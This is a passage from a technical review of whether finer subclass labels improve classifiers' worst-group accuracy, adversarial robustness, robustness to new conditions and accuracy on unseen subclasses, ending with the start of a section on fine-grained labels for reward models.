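Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, discarding examples averaged 82.2%, compared with 81.3% for group DRO, and made training about seven times faster. Ordinary training also did far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' tests, reaching 79.7% on CelebA compared with 47.8% in theirs. Some of group DRO's original advantage may therefore reflect how thoroughly the researchers tuned the alternatives.

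Throwing away over 95% of the images can help, and *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a theoretical explanation for linear SVMs, whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples. When extreme examples are fairly common, a large group has more of them than a small one and can push the boundary into the small group's region. Making the groups equal in size removes that advantage.

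Newer comparisons show no clear winner between group DRO and DFR, a method that retrains only the last layer of an ordinary network on balanced data. *SAGE* (2026) lists group DRO at 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, and DFR at 92.9% and 88.3%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected the networks more strongly than DFR but took longer to train.

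Some recent tables also combine results from differently tuned experiments. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.4% for group DRO and 87.6% for equal sampling on Waterbirds. The group DRO figure matches Sagawa and colleagues' result, and the equal sampling figure matches that of Idrissi and colleagues, who found that the two methods performed almost equally well in their own test.

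Group labels mattered most for choosing between trained networks. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, group DRO's average score fell by 14.9 points. Equal sampling of the coarse classes, which needs no group labels in training, scored 4.3 points below group DRO when both used group labels for validation. *SAGE* reports a larger gap for JTT, a method that trains a second network with extra copies of the examples the first one got wrong. JTT's worst-subclass accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% with group labels in the validation set and 40.6% without them.

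A team that can get only a few subclass labels should therefore put them in the validation set first. Papers often describe a method as free of group labels if it doesn't train on them, so it is easy to miss that the method may still need them for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group information to choose the final network. GEORGE avoids this by using its clusters for validation too. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) also uses no true group labels for training or selection, and instead runs k-means on tabular data.

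All these methods can miss groups that neither people nor algorithms have identified. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives the example of a pandemic, in which the groups that matter later may differ from those known at the start. Group DRO also assumes that only the proportions of the groups will change, not the kinds of examples within them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) built versions of CelebA and Waterbirds to test the harder case in which the examples within the minority group also change.

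## Robustness to perturbed inputs and new conditions

Finer labels may also help a classifier stay accurate when someone tampers with an image or when the images come from somewhere new. The evidence on tampering is mostly theory with a few small experiments, while the evidence on new conditions comes from a large study of pretraining.

### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier misclassify it. A CIFAR-10 photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and the attacker adds a small amount ρ_i to each. Every test limits these amounts, because otherwise the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck.

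There are two common limits. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to any single number. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall length of the change:

‖ρ‖ = √(Σ_i ρ_i²)

If black is 0 and white is 1, changing every number by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55. An attacker limited to the same ℓ2 size could instead change only one number, by 0.55.

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the limit. Testers can't try every perturbation, so they usually run an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how each input number affects the loss, takes a small step that raises the loss, shrinks the perturbation if it has exceeded the limit, and repeats. A stronger attack might succeed where PGD fails, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

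### How coarse training can blend features

*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness to attacks, reports the hypothesis that coarse labels make networks more vulnerable, even when every label is correct, because the networks learn poorer internal features. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for a small two-layer network.

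Their data consist of k clusters, which act as the subclasses. Each cluster has a centre, a d-dimensional vector of length √d, and the centres are at right angles to one another. Each data point is a centre plus random noise. The clusters are divided between two coarse classes in similar numbers. Unlike in Hong and colleagues' model, the subclasses of a coarse class share no feature.

Suppose the clusters are breeds of dog and cat. Under coarse labels, every neuron on the "dog" side soon responds to every dog image, and all the dog images have nearly the same loss. Each breed therefore pushes a neuron's weights equally hard, and the weights come to point along the average of all the dog centres. Li and colleagues call this feature averaging. Coarse training here learns all the subclass features but blends them into one direction, whereas in Hong and colleagues' model it neglects them.

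A short calculation shows why the blend is easy to attack. Let half of the k breeds be dogs and half cats, let each side's weights be the sum of its centres, and ignore the noise. A poodle then scores d on the dog side and 0 on the cat side. The attacker subtracts a small multiple ε of every dog centre from the image and adds the same multiple of every cat centre. This lowers the dog score by εkd/2 and raises the cat score by εkd/2, so the answer flips once ε exceeds 1/k. The perturbation combines k centres at right angles, each of length √d, so its size is ε√(kd). At the flipping point this is

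√(kd) / k = √(d/k)

The attack is cheap because each of its k small parts helps to move the same two scores.

If every breed has its own neuron, most parts of the perturbation don't help the attacker, who has to push the poodle about halfway to the centre of a single cat breed. This takes a perturbation of size √(d/2), where d is the number of input values. With 3,072 input values and 10 breeds, the coarse network fails at a perturbation size of about 17.5 and the network with separate neurons at about 39. The ratio between the two sizes is √(k/2), where k is the number of breeds, so the advantage of separate neurons grows with k.

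### What the theorems prove

Li and colleagues prove that training on either coarse labels or cluster labels gives nearly perfect accuracy on unperturbed examples. With coarse labels, robust accuracy falls almost to zero once perturbations reach a size proportional to √(d/k), but it stays nearly perfect up to a fixed fraction of √d if the classifier is trained on cluster labels and its subclass probabilities are added up. No classifier could tolerate perturbations more than a constant factor larger, because the cluster centres are only about √d apart.

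The proof uses a fraction of one tenth. By the calculation above, √d/10 exceeds √(d/k) only when there are more than 100 clusters, so for fewer clusters the theorems do not establish that the fine network is more robust. They also require d to grow at least as fast as k^10. If the unspecified constant is 1, a hundred clusters would need examples with 10^20 numbers each. These requirements are probably much stricter than necessary, because a simulation with 10 clusters and 3,072 numbers per example showed the predicted advantage for finer labels.

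Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network in which each breed's neuron has weights equal to that breed's centre plus the sum of all the centres for its species. On a poodle, the "poodle" output is about 2d, the other dog outputs are about d and the cat outputs are about 0. The network classifies every breed correctly with almost no loss. But the weights of every dog neuron still include the sum of the dog centres, and a perturbation proportional to √(d/k) is enough to make the network misclassify inputs.

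The theorem for cluster labels therefore relies on the usual training procedure, gradient descent, not producing such a network. Li and colleagues prove that it doesn't when training starts from very small weights and takes very small steps. In their simulations, the blending under coarse labels also depended on those conditions. It persisted when they raised the number of examples from 1,000 to 50,000, so it did not depend on a shortage of data.

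### Attacks on digits and photographs

To see whether the effect appears in deep networks, Li and colleagues trained 18-layer networks from scratch on two tasks. The coarse task on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was to tell odd from even. The coarse task on CIFAR-10 was to tell a class of planes, cars, birds, cats and deer from a class of dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. For each task, they trained one network on the 2 coarse labels and one on the 10 subclass labels, then attacked both with PGD at a range of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits on the perturbation.

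On both datasets and under both kinds of limit on the perturbations, the network trained on 10 labels kept higher robust accuracy as the perturbations grew. Li and colleagues publish these results as curves without exact numbers, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. They also computed the coarse answer by adding logits, whereas their theorem adds probabilities. Because each coarse class has five subclasses, this gives neither class an unfair advantage.

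Both groupings probably favour finer labels. Odd digits have little in common visually, and neither do planes and deer, so the coarse task needs many of the boundaries between subclasses. Chen and colleagues and Pirovano and colleagues also found larger gains in ordinary accuracy on mixed groupings. Separating animals from vehicles would be a harder test. It would also help to compare how far each network's accuracy falls from its level on unperturbed images, because a network that starts higher can have higher robust accuracy even if its accuracy falls just as far.

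Li and colleagues also looked for the blending directly by retraining only the last two layers of a network already trained on CIFAR-10. With 2 labels, the weights for each label pointed about equally towards all five of its subclasses, while with 10 labels each group of weights pointed mainly towards one subclass. They found the same pattern using features from CLIP. So the last layers can blend subclasses that the rest of the network has already separated. This fits the theory but does not prove that blending made the deep networks vulnerable.

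Adversarial training is an established alternative to finer labels. It perturbs the training examples to cause errors and teaches the network to classify the perturbed versions correctly. On the simulated clusters, it made a coarse-trained network much more robust, though slightly less robust than one trained on cluster labels. This comparison favors finer labels, because the labels corresponded exactly to the clusters that generated the data. Breed or species labels are unlikely to match the structure of real photographs as closely. Adversarial training needs no extra labels, and a team could use both methods together.

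Training on several tasks at once may also improve robustness. According to *It Is All About Data*, a network that learns both to locate objects and to estimate their distance, for example, becomes more robust, even to attacks on only one of the tasks. This is mildly encouraging for networks with separate coarse and fine heads. But a fine label determines the coarse label, so those two tasks overlap far more than location and distance do.

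### Attacking the merged answer

A test of a fine-trained classifier can easily use the wrong attack. The table compares two possible attacks on the cat photograph from the earlier example.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Fine loss | Coarse loss | Coarse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.36 | Animal |
| Towards "dog" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 0.36 | Animal |
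| Towards "car" | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.39 | 0.80 | Vehicle |

An attack that maximises the fine loss would push the input towards "dog", which leaves the coarse answer unchanged. If the tester then counted only coarse errors, the fine-trained network would look more robust than it is. Counting every change of subclass as a failure would make it look less robust than it is.

The attack should therefore target the merged output. For two coarse classes A and B, it can try to lower S_A − S_B, where S_C is the logarithm of the summed exponentials from the previous section. This difference equals ln P(A) − ln P(B), so its sign gives the coarse answer. It also keeps changing when the probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds them off. Li and colleagues likewise merged the ten outputs into a single two-class score before measuring robust accuracy.

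Ma (2025), in a doctoral thesis, defines hierarchical adversarial examples as those that make a classifier get the coarse class wrong, and develops an attack to generate them. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) presents one attack that stops when the coarse label changes and another that stops when the fine label changes but the coarse one does not. Both attacks are for classifiers that choose a coarse label first and then a fine label within it, so they would need adapting to a classifier that adds up subclass probabilities.

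*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) instead protects the coarse answer by training one network on the coarse labels and a separate network for each coarse class to distinguish its subclasses, all with adversarial defences. The coarse network is not trained on subclass labels, so its robustness is not evidence that finer labels help. No independent replication of Li and colleagues' comparison appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, with or without adversarial attacks.

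### Measuring effective robustness

Changed conditions differ from attacks because nobody picks the changes to cause errors. Images from a new camera may have different lighting, backgrounds and angles, and these differences can alter an image far more than a typical adversarial perturbation does.

Effective robustness is how much better a network scores under new conditions than its score under familiar conditions predicts. Researchers make that prediction by fitting a line to many networks' scores under both conditions.

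Suppose the line predicts a new-condition score of 0.8 times the familiar score, minus 10. A network that scores 60 under familiar conditions should score 38 under new ones. If it scores 44, its effective robustness is 6 points. Another network scores 70 under familiar conditions and 46 under new ones. Its new-condition score is higher than the first network's, but its effective robustness is zero because the line predicts 46.

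Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, used this measure to study what makes pretraining useful. They pretrained networks on ImageNet, then trained them further to recognise 182 animal species in about 130,000 photographs from camera traps, which are triggered by passing wildlife. One test set came from the same cameras on different days, and the other from cameras not used in training. They scored the networks by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged so that rare species counted as much as common ones.

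Ramanujan and colleagues used five families of network and varied the length of the further training to get a range of scores. They then fitted a line for each kind of pretraining and compared the lines' heights. The line for networks pretrained on ImageNet was clearly higher than the line for those trained only on the camera images.

### Merging ImageNet's labels

Ramanujan and colleagues varied label granularity by using WordNet to merge ImageNet's 1,000 labels into broader ones, while keeping the images the same. Effective robustness was highest with all 1,000 labels. It fell slightly with 232 labels, fell no further with 85 or 37, and dropped noticeably again with 17. Networks pretrained with only 5 labels were still clearly more robust than those without pretraining. On iNaturalist, merging 5,089 labels into 13 also reduced effective robustness.

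The number of pretraining images mattered more than the number of labels. With all 1,000 labels, pretraining on 25,000 images still helped considerably, but pretraining on 5,000, a cut of about 250-fold, gave roughly the same robustness as no pretraining. A 200-fold cut in the number of labels, by comparison, left part of the benefit. For similar tasks, collecting more images with coarse labels may be a better use of money than refining the labels on a small set.

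In another experiment in the same paper, Ramanujan and colleagues fixed the total at 60,000 images and varied how many ImageNet classes the images came from, so that 100 classes, for instance, would have 600 images each. Using four times as many classes, with a quarter as many images in each, made no difference to effective robustness. The result was the same with 300,000 images. This experiment could be mistaken for a test of label granularity, but the images changed along with the number of classes.

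Finer labels may still make a difference. Using fewer classes replaces all the pictures of some things with pictures of others, but each remaining label is as narrow as before, so "poodle", if it remains, still means "poodle". Merging classes keeps every picture and changes "poodle" to "dog". Only merging tests whether finer labels on the same images help, and that test showed a benefit.

In a third experiment, Ramanujan and colleagues kept 16 coarse labels fixed and drew the images for each from 4, 8 or 12 subclasses, keeping the total number of images the same. The extra variety had no effect on robustness to new cameras, which is separate from whether the classifier recognises new subclasses. So varied images alone probably do not explain the benefit of finer labels in the merging experiment.

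*Nested Learning For Multi-Granular Tasks* (2020) compared networks trained on finely labelled images with networks trained on the same images plus extra ones with coarser labels. The extra data made fine predictions more robust to distortions and attacks. Because the labels and images changed together, the gain may have come from the additional images rather than their coarser labels. The result also concerns fine predictions, not coarse ones.

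### How far the camera result extends

Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned all their networks on the same 182 species labels and did not merge the predictions into coarse classes. Finer pretraining labels could therefore help only through the features that survived fine-tuning. The results support the idea that finer labels produce more robust features, but they do not measure how well a classifier that adds up subclass probabilities would perform on images from new cameras.

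The subject of the labels also mattered little. Pretraining on ImageNet's 600 object classes gave about the same effective robustness as pretraining on its 400 animal classes, with similar numbers of images, even though the final task involved only animals. Versions of CLIP, which learned from captions instead of class labels, fell on the same line as the networks pretrained on ImageNet. A team that starts from such a network may already have most of the robustness that fine pretraining labels could provide, though no experiment here tested that directly.

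Results also vary with the change in conditions. Ramanujan and colleagues note that pretraining does not raise the line on some datasets, such as a collection of satellite images. They also tried DomainNet, which has pictures of the same kinds of objects in several styles. For most pairs of styles, pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch fell on similar lines, so pretraining gave little benefit that finer labels could increase.

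The exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches, where label granularity mattered much more than it had for the cameras. Merging the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 232 reduced effective robustness to about the level of networks without pretraining. Pretraining on as few as 25,000 images with all 1,000 labels still gave some benefit, so it did more for robustness than pretraining on all of ImageNet with the merged labels, the reverse of what the camera results would suggest.

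## Testing on subclasses absent from training

Besides familiar animals photographed by a new camera, a classifier may have to label kinds of animal that were absent from its training photographs. Researchers test this by training it on some breeds of dog and cat, then checking whether it labels other breeds correctly as "dog" or "cat". As with the fox in the earlier example, a fine-trained classifier has no output for a new breed, so its coarse answer depends on the probabilities it gives the familiar breeds.

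### How to hold out whole subclasses

An ordinary test set contains new photographs of the same breeds used in training, so it can't be used to measure accuracy on unseen subclasses. Santurkar and colleagues built the BREEDS tests by grouping ImageNet's existing classes into broader ones, so that the original classes became subclasses. They randomly split the subclasses of each coarse class, using half for training and half for testing. Both halves come from ImageNet, so differences in collection methods can't explain a drop in accuracy.

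| Task | Coarse classes | Subclasses in each | Used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 13 | 20 | 10 |
| ENTITY-30 | 30 | 8 | 4 |
| LIVING-17 | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| NON-LIVING-26 | 26 | 4 | 2 |

The test is fair only if the subclasses of a coarse class look alike. WordNet groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings", but pictures of one don't help in recognising the other. Santurkar and colleagues therefore regrouped the classes by appearance. They then showed annotators photographs from two unnamed coarse classes and asked them to sort photographs of new subclasses into the two groups. The annotators' accuracy fell only slightly, whereas most networks lost more than 30%. The two drops are not directly comparable, because the annotators had only two groups to choose from.

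Santurkar and colleagues also retrained the last layer of their networks on images of the new subclasses, which recovered only part of the lost accuracy. This suggests that the networks' features were inadequate. Networks that were more accurate on familiar subclasses tended to keep a larger share of that accuracy on new ones. Finer labels could therefore raise accuracy on new subclasses just by raising it on familiar ones. A fair comparison has to adjust for this, as measures of effective robustness do.

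### Experiments with subclass labels

One half of the comparison has been done. In *Learning Structured Representations by Embedding Class Hierarchy with Fast Optimal Transport*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) trained networks on subclass labels, added up the probabilities within each coarse class, and measured coarse accuracy on subclasses left out of training. On CIFAR-10, for example, they trained on deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, then tested whether the network classified birds and cats as animals, and planes and cars as transport. The table gives coarse accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

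| Dataset | Subclasses seen in training | Unseen subclasses |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.58 | 87.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.17 | 43.09 |
| iNaturalist | 94.63 | 38.81 |

Even on the easy CIFAR-10 task, the error rate rose about thirtyfold, from 0.42% to 12.70%. Subclass labels don't prevent large drops in accuracy on new subclasses. But the main results don't include a network trained only on coarse labels, so we can't tell from them whether subclass labels made the drops smaller or larger.

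*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) compared coarse and fine labels for skin disease. The classifier was meant to recognise 26 common conditions and flag anything rarer for a clinician. The study divided 199 rare conditions into training (68), validation (66) and test (65) sets, with no condition in more than one. One network had a single label for all the rare training conditions. Another had a label for each of the 68, and its score for "rare" was the sum of their probabilities. Both networks had a separate label for each common condition.

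Roy and colleagues also tried adding an extra coarse loss to the fine one:

L = L_fine + λ L_coarse

L_coarse penalises the network only for confusing rare conditions with common ones. Dividing the combined loss by 1 + λ gives the weighted loss that Pirovano and colleagues proposed but did not test, with β = 1/(1 + λ). The table shows averages over five runs, in per cent. The AUC measures how well the "rare" score separates unseen rare conditions from common ones. The false-positive rate is measured at the threshold that gives a 95% true-positive rate, and the last column is accuracy at naming the common conditions.

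| Labels for rare conditions | λ | AUC | False-positive rate | Common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | | 75.6 | 72.3 | 72.8 |
| 68 | 0 | 78.3 | 72.9 | 75.6 |
| 68 | 0.1 | 79.4 | 65.9 | 74.0 |
| 68 | 0.5 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 62.6 |
| 68 | 1 | 71.3 | 80.7 | 50.5 |

Separate labels raised the AUC by 2.7 points, well beyond the variation between runs. The training set had only about 16 cases per rare condition, and only one or two for some conditions. But the false-positive rate did not improve until Roy and colleagues added a coarse loss with a small weight. Weights of λ = 0.5 or more made results worse.

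This is encouraging evidence, but it may not carry over to dogs and cats. The rare conditions are grouped together by their rarity, so the network may have succeeded mainly by learning more precisely what the common conditions look like. Roy and colleagues also divided only one of the two coarse classes and started from a pretrained network. They used only one set of held-out conditions, so the variation between runs doesn't show how the gain would change with a different set.

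Pellegrini and colleagues ran similar experiments on deepfakes and found that training on generator labels instead lowered the AUC on images from new generators. The results may differ because new generators leave traces unlike those of older ones, whereas a new skin condition resembles several known ones, but neither study tested this explanation.

Finer labels can also help a network tell new classes apart, which is a different skill. *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels* (Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained on 351 fine classes with networks trained on the 20 coarse classes that contain them. Given one labelled image from each of five new classes, the fine-trained networks sorted further images into those five with 70.2% accuracy, and the coarse-trained networks with 61.6%. With five labelled images per class, the figures were 85.0%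 and 75.7%.

So features learned from fine labels are useful beyond the training classes. But this task measures how well a network tells new classes apart, given labelled examples of each. To classify a new breed as a dog without any examples of that breed, a network has to place it closer to the familiar dogs than to the cats. Features that separate breeds well might or might not do that.

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether finer labels make ordinary image classifiers robust to unseen subclasses. Such a test would train one network on coarse labels and another on subclass labels for the same photographs, with every coarse class divided into subclasses, and then compare their coarse accuracy on subclasses held out of training. The two closest experiments gave conflicting results.

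### Broader labels instead of finer ones

Subclass labels alone may not help, because the identity that splits the fine loss into a coarse loss and a within-class loss holds for any grouping of the subclasses. With cat, dog, car and truck, for example, the fine loss also equals the coarse loss for separating cats and trucks from dogs and cars, plus the within-class loss for that grouping. Fine labels therefore contain no information about which subclasses belong together. If a fox gets most of its probability from "cat" and "dog", that is because the network represents foxes as similar to cats and dogs. Coarse labels directly train the network to give cats and dogs the same answer.

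Zeng and colleagues supplied the missing information by adding a term to the loss that encourages the network to place subclasses of the same coarse class close together in its feature space. The best version of the term for each dataset raised coarse accuracy on unseen subclasses by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on iNaturalist. One version lowered accuracy on iNaturalist by 1.9 points, so the gains depend on how the term measures distance.

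Labels broader than the coarse class can help too. Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, added these labels and hid all subclass labels from the network. To classify a dog, their network first predicts "mammal", then "carnivore", then "dog", with a separate head for each level. During training, a head learns from an image only if all the broader heads classified it correctly.

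The table compares this method, called conditional training, with ordinary training on the coarse classes and with Branch-CNN, an earlier method that combines the losses from all levels in a weighted sum. It shows coarse accuracy on unseen subclasses, in per cent, for 18-layer networks. Mukherjee and colleagues built the two custom sets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Branch-CNN | Conditional training |
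|---|---|---|---|
| LIVING-17 | 57.02 | 58.80 | 60.53 |
| NON-LIVING-26 | 42.06 | 42.29 | 42.93 |
| ENTITY-30 | 49.62 | | 50.32 |
| Custom set 1 | 49.53 | 51.64 | 53.92 |
| Custom set 2 | 55.47 | 58.53 | 59.28 |

Mukherjee and colleagues summarise the improvement as up to 3%. The gain was 3.5 points on LIVING-17 but less than one point on the other two BREEDS tasks. Broader labels also made mistakes less severe, measured by how far apart the true and predicted classes are in the hierarchy. On NON-LIVING-26, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 87.4% on familiar subclasses but rose on unseen ones, so testing only familiar subclasses would have missed the improvement.

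These results support hierarchical supervision but are not evidence for finer labels, because every label that Mukherjee and colleagues added was broader than the task required. A broad label such as "mammal" may push the network towards features that new breeds share with old ones, whereas "poodle" rewards features that distinguish poodles.

The custom sets also show how much a held-out test depends on its taxonomy. In one set, the network learned "big fish" from three kinds of shark and then had to apply the label to stingrays, grey whales and killer whales. Whales are mammals, so a network that correctly didn't label them as fish would have been scored as wrong.

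### What the feature model implies for a new breed

Hong and colleagues' theorems don't cover new breeds, so applying their model to one is an inference, and it needs one addition. If a new breed's feature is at right angles to all the others, as in the original model, no existing detector responds to it. For a new breed whose coat looks somewhat like a poodle's, we can instead write its feature as

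n = 0.6 p + 0.8 q

where p is the poodle feature and q is a direction that no detector recognises. The poodle detectors then respond to the new coat at about 60% of their usual strength.

In the earlier example of a coarse-trained network, the common dog feature adds 10 to the "dog" score and the poodle feature adds 0.2. We can suppose that in the fine-trained network each of these features adds 5 to the "poodle" score, and that the common dog feature also adds 5 to the score of every other dog breed. We also suppose that the same numbers apply to cats. The close-ups below don't show the common dog feature, but they contain the common cat feature at 5% of its usual strength. Each cell gives the dog score and then the cat score. For the fine-trained network, these are the highest scores of any dog breed and any cat breed.

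| Photograph of the new breed | Coarse-trained | Fine-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dog, coat unlike any training breed's | 10, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Close-up, coat partly like a poodle's | 0.12, 0.50 | 3.00, 0.25 |
| Close-up, coat unlike any training breed's | 0, 0.50 | 0, 0.25 |
| Half-hidden dog, coat partly like a Persian cat's | 5.00, 0.12 | 2.50, 3.00 |

Both networks recognise the whole dog from the common feature alone, so finer labels make no difference there. Finer labels do help with the first close-up. A bichon frise's curly coat, for example, resembles a poodle's, and the network trained on finer labels has learned the poodle's coat well enough to use the resemblance. The coarse-trained network has barely learned the poodle feature, so the trace of cat determines its answer.

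Finer labels don't help with the second close-up. A Mexican hairless dog might have no coat feature in common with any breed in training. The fine-trained network has strong poodle and terrier detectors, but they don't respond, and both networks classify the image as "cat".

Finer labels hurt in the last row. The new breed's coat resembles a Persian cat's, and the network trained on fine labels has learned that coat so well that it outweighs the evidence from the half-visible dog. Under the model, then, finer labels help only when a new subclass shares features with old subclasses of its own coarse class, and they can hurt when it resembles another class.

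These results depend on the aggregation rule. Suppose there are 50 breeds of each animal and we add up their probabilities instead of taking the highest score. The half-hidden dog then gets a 90% probability of being a dog, because the common dog feature raises the scores of all 50 dog breeds while the coat raises the score of only one cat breed. The close-up that resembles a poodle gets only 52%, because the faint trace of cat raises the scores of all 50 cat breeds. Compared with taking the highest score, adding probabilities gives more influence to common features and less to a resemblance to one subclass.

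These scores are only illustrative. Real features overlap in more complicated ways, and a deep network may build a detector for "curly coat" that responds to many breeds from the start. Still, the model predicts that the benefit of finer labels should depend on which training subclasses the new one resembles, and an experiment could check this.

### A decisive experiment

ENTITY-13 is the most suitable BREEDS task because each coarse class has 20 subclasses. LIVING-17 leaves only two per class for training, so its subclass labels would add little. The 20 subclasses in each ENTITY-13 class could be divided at random into ten for training, four for choosing the settings and six for the final test. Roy and colleagues also used separate conditions for validation. This prevents researchers from tuning a method to the test subclasses.

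ENTITY-13 has about 334,000 training images, or roughly 1,285 per subclass, so the ten training subclasses in each class would supply about 167,000 in total. Every network would train on these same images, and only the labels would differ.

| Training labels | Number of labels | What the comparison with true subclasses would show |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse classes | 13 | Whether finer labels help at all |
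| True subclasses | 130 | |
| Clusters within each coarse class | 130 | Whether human labels are worth their cost |
| Random subclasses within each coarse class | 130 | Whether the content of the labels matters |

The clusters should come from features of a network trained only on the training images. CLIP's features would be more convenient, but CLIP was probably trained on captioned pictures of the held-out breeds, which could influence its clusters. Training one more network on the true subclasses with a small extra coarse loss would also be worthwhile, since that did best in Roy and colleagues' test.

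The held-out subclasses are not used in training, so all their images can be used for testing. With 1,285 images and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error for one subclass is about 1.4 points, compared with 6.9 for the 50 images in the usual test set. But if the gain from finer labels varies between subclasses with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 78 held-out subclasses has a standard error of 10/√78, or about 1.1 points, however many images each subclass has. Several random splits would therefore be more informative than several training runs on one split, though the experiment needs both.

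The choice of split can affect scores considerably. Bukchin and colleagues tested how well networks could identify held-out subclasses from one example of each, using two of Santurkar and colleagues' hand-made splits of LIVING-17, one mild and one harsh. A coarse-trained network scored 43.1% on the mild split and 36.7% on the harsh one.

To test the prediction about shared features, researchers would need to measure how far each held-out subclass's average image features are from those of the nearest training subclass in its own coarse class, and from those of the nearest training subclass in any other coarse class. They should measure both distances with a separate reference network, because otherwise the results would depend on the labels under test. That network can train on all 260 subclasses, since it only measures similarity.

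If the inference from Hong and colleagues' model is right, finer labels should help most when the held-out subclass closely resembles a training subclass in the same coarse class. The benefit should shrink as the held-out subclass becomes less like anything in training, and finer labels could hurt when the closest match belongs to another coarse class. Accuracy will probably fall with distance from the nearest training subclass whichever labels are used, so the plot should show how the difference in accuracy between the fine-trained and coarse-trained networks changes with that distance.

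The whole experiment should run once with networks trained from scratch and once with pretrained ones. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet has already trained on labelled images of every BREEDS subclass, so none of them is unseen. One solution is to remove the held-out subclasses from the pretraining images, and another is to use subclasses that did not exist at the time of pretraining, such as new image generators. If the held-out subclasses stay in the pretraining data, the experiment can still show whether finer labels help when only the later training omits a subclass, which is common in practice.

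The claim holds only if a model trained on the true subclass labels outperforms one trained on the coarse labels on held-out subclasses, and by more than its advantage on familiar subclasses predicts. It must also outperform a model trained on the random labels. If labels from clustering worked equally well, finer labels would still be useful, but there would be little reason to pay people to assign them. A gain limited to breeds similar to those in training would support a narrower claim, and the distances between the held-out and training breeds would show roughly how far it extends.

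## Splitting value labels into finer ones

Value labels usually shape an AI system through a second model, either a reward model or a safety classifier. Developers can train this second model on one broad judgement per reply, such as "better" or "harmful", or on finer judgements, much as they can train an image classifier on dog breeds instead of "dog".

### How a single label trains a model

A reward model reads a prompt and a reply and outputs one score, R. To train it, annotators look at pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Applying softmax to the two scores gives the probability that an annotator prefers the first reply:

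P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

The loss is cross-entropy, with the annotator's choice as the correct label. If the two replies score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the annotator chose the first reply and 1.31 if they chose the second.

Developers then use the reward model to train a language model, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model usually gives one score for the whole reply, after the last word. The label "better" doesn't record whether the annotator liked the reply for its accuracy, its kindness or its length.

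A safety classifier sorts prompts or replies into "safe" and "unsafe". Many are language models trained with cross-entropy loss to write one of those two words first. The label "unsafe" is as uninformative as "better", because it covers both a threat and a stolen address.

### Four kinds of finer label

Suppose a user asks about a painkiller and an assistant replies, "Take no more than eight tablets a day. You can drink as much alcohol as you like with them." A broad label would mark the reply only as harmful. There are at least four ways to add detail to that label.

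| Finer label | What the annotator records | For this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of wrong | Which faults the reply has | False statement |
| Severity | How bad it is | Level 3 of 4 |
| Separate scores | How it does on each value | Fairly helpful, but harmful |
| Place | Which part is at fault | The second sentence |

Severity levels are the closest match to subclasses because every harmful reply has exactly one level, which means the levels' probabilities can be added. If a classifier gives levels 0 to 4 probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, the reply has a 70% chance of being harmful when level 1 and above count as harmful, and a 40% chance when only level 2 and above count. A platform can therefore move the boundary without retraining the classifier.

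The other labels fit the definition of a subclass less well. Kinds of fault overlap, because one reply can have several. Helpfulness and harmlessness are separate reasons to prefer a reply, not narrower versions of "better". The location of a fault doesn't divide replies into classes, but it shows the model which words led to the label.

### Marking the fault and where it lies

The clearest test of labelling where in a text a problem occurs is in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Wu, Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue web sentences without toxic language. The rewards were based on toxicity ratings from 0 to 1 by Perspective, an existing classifier. One version of the training gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal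 to the text's toxicity before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterwards.

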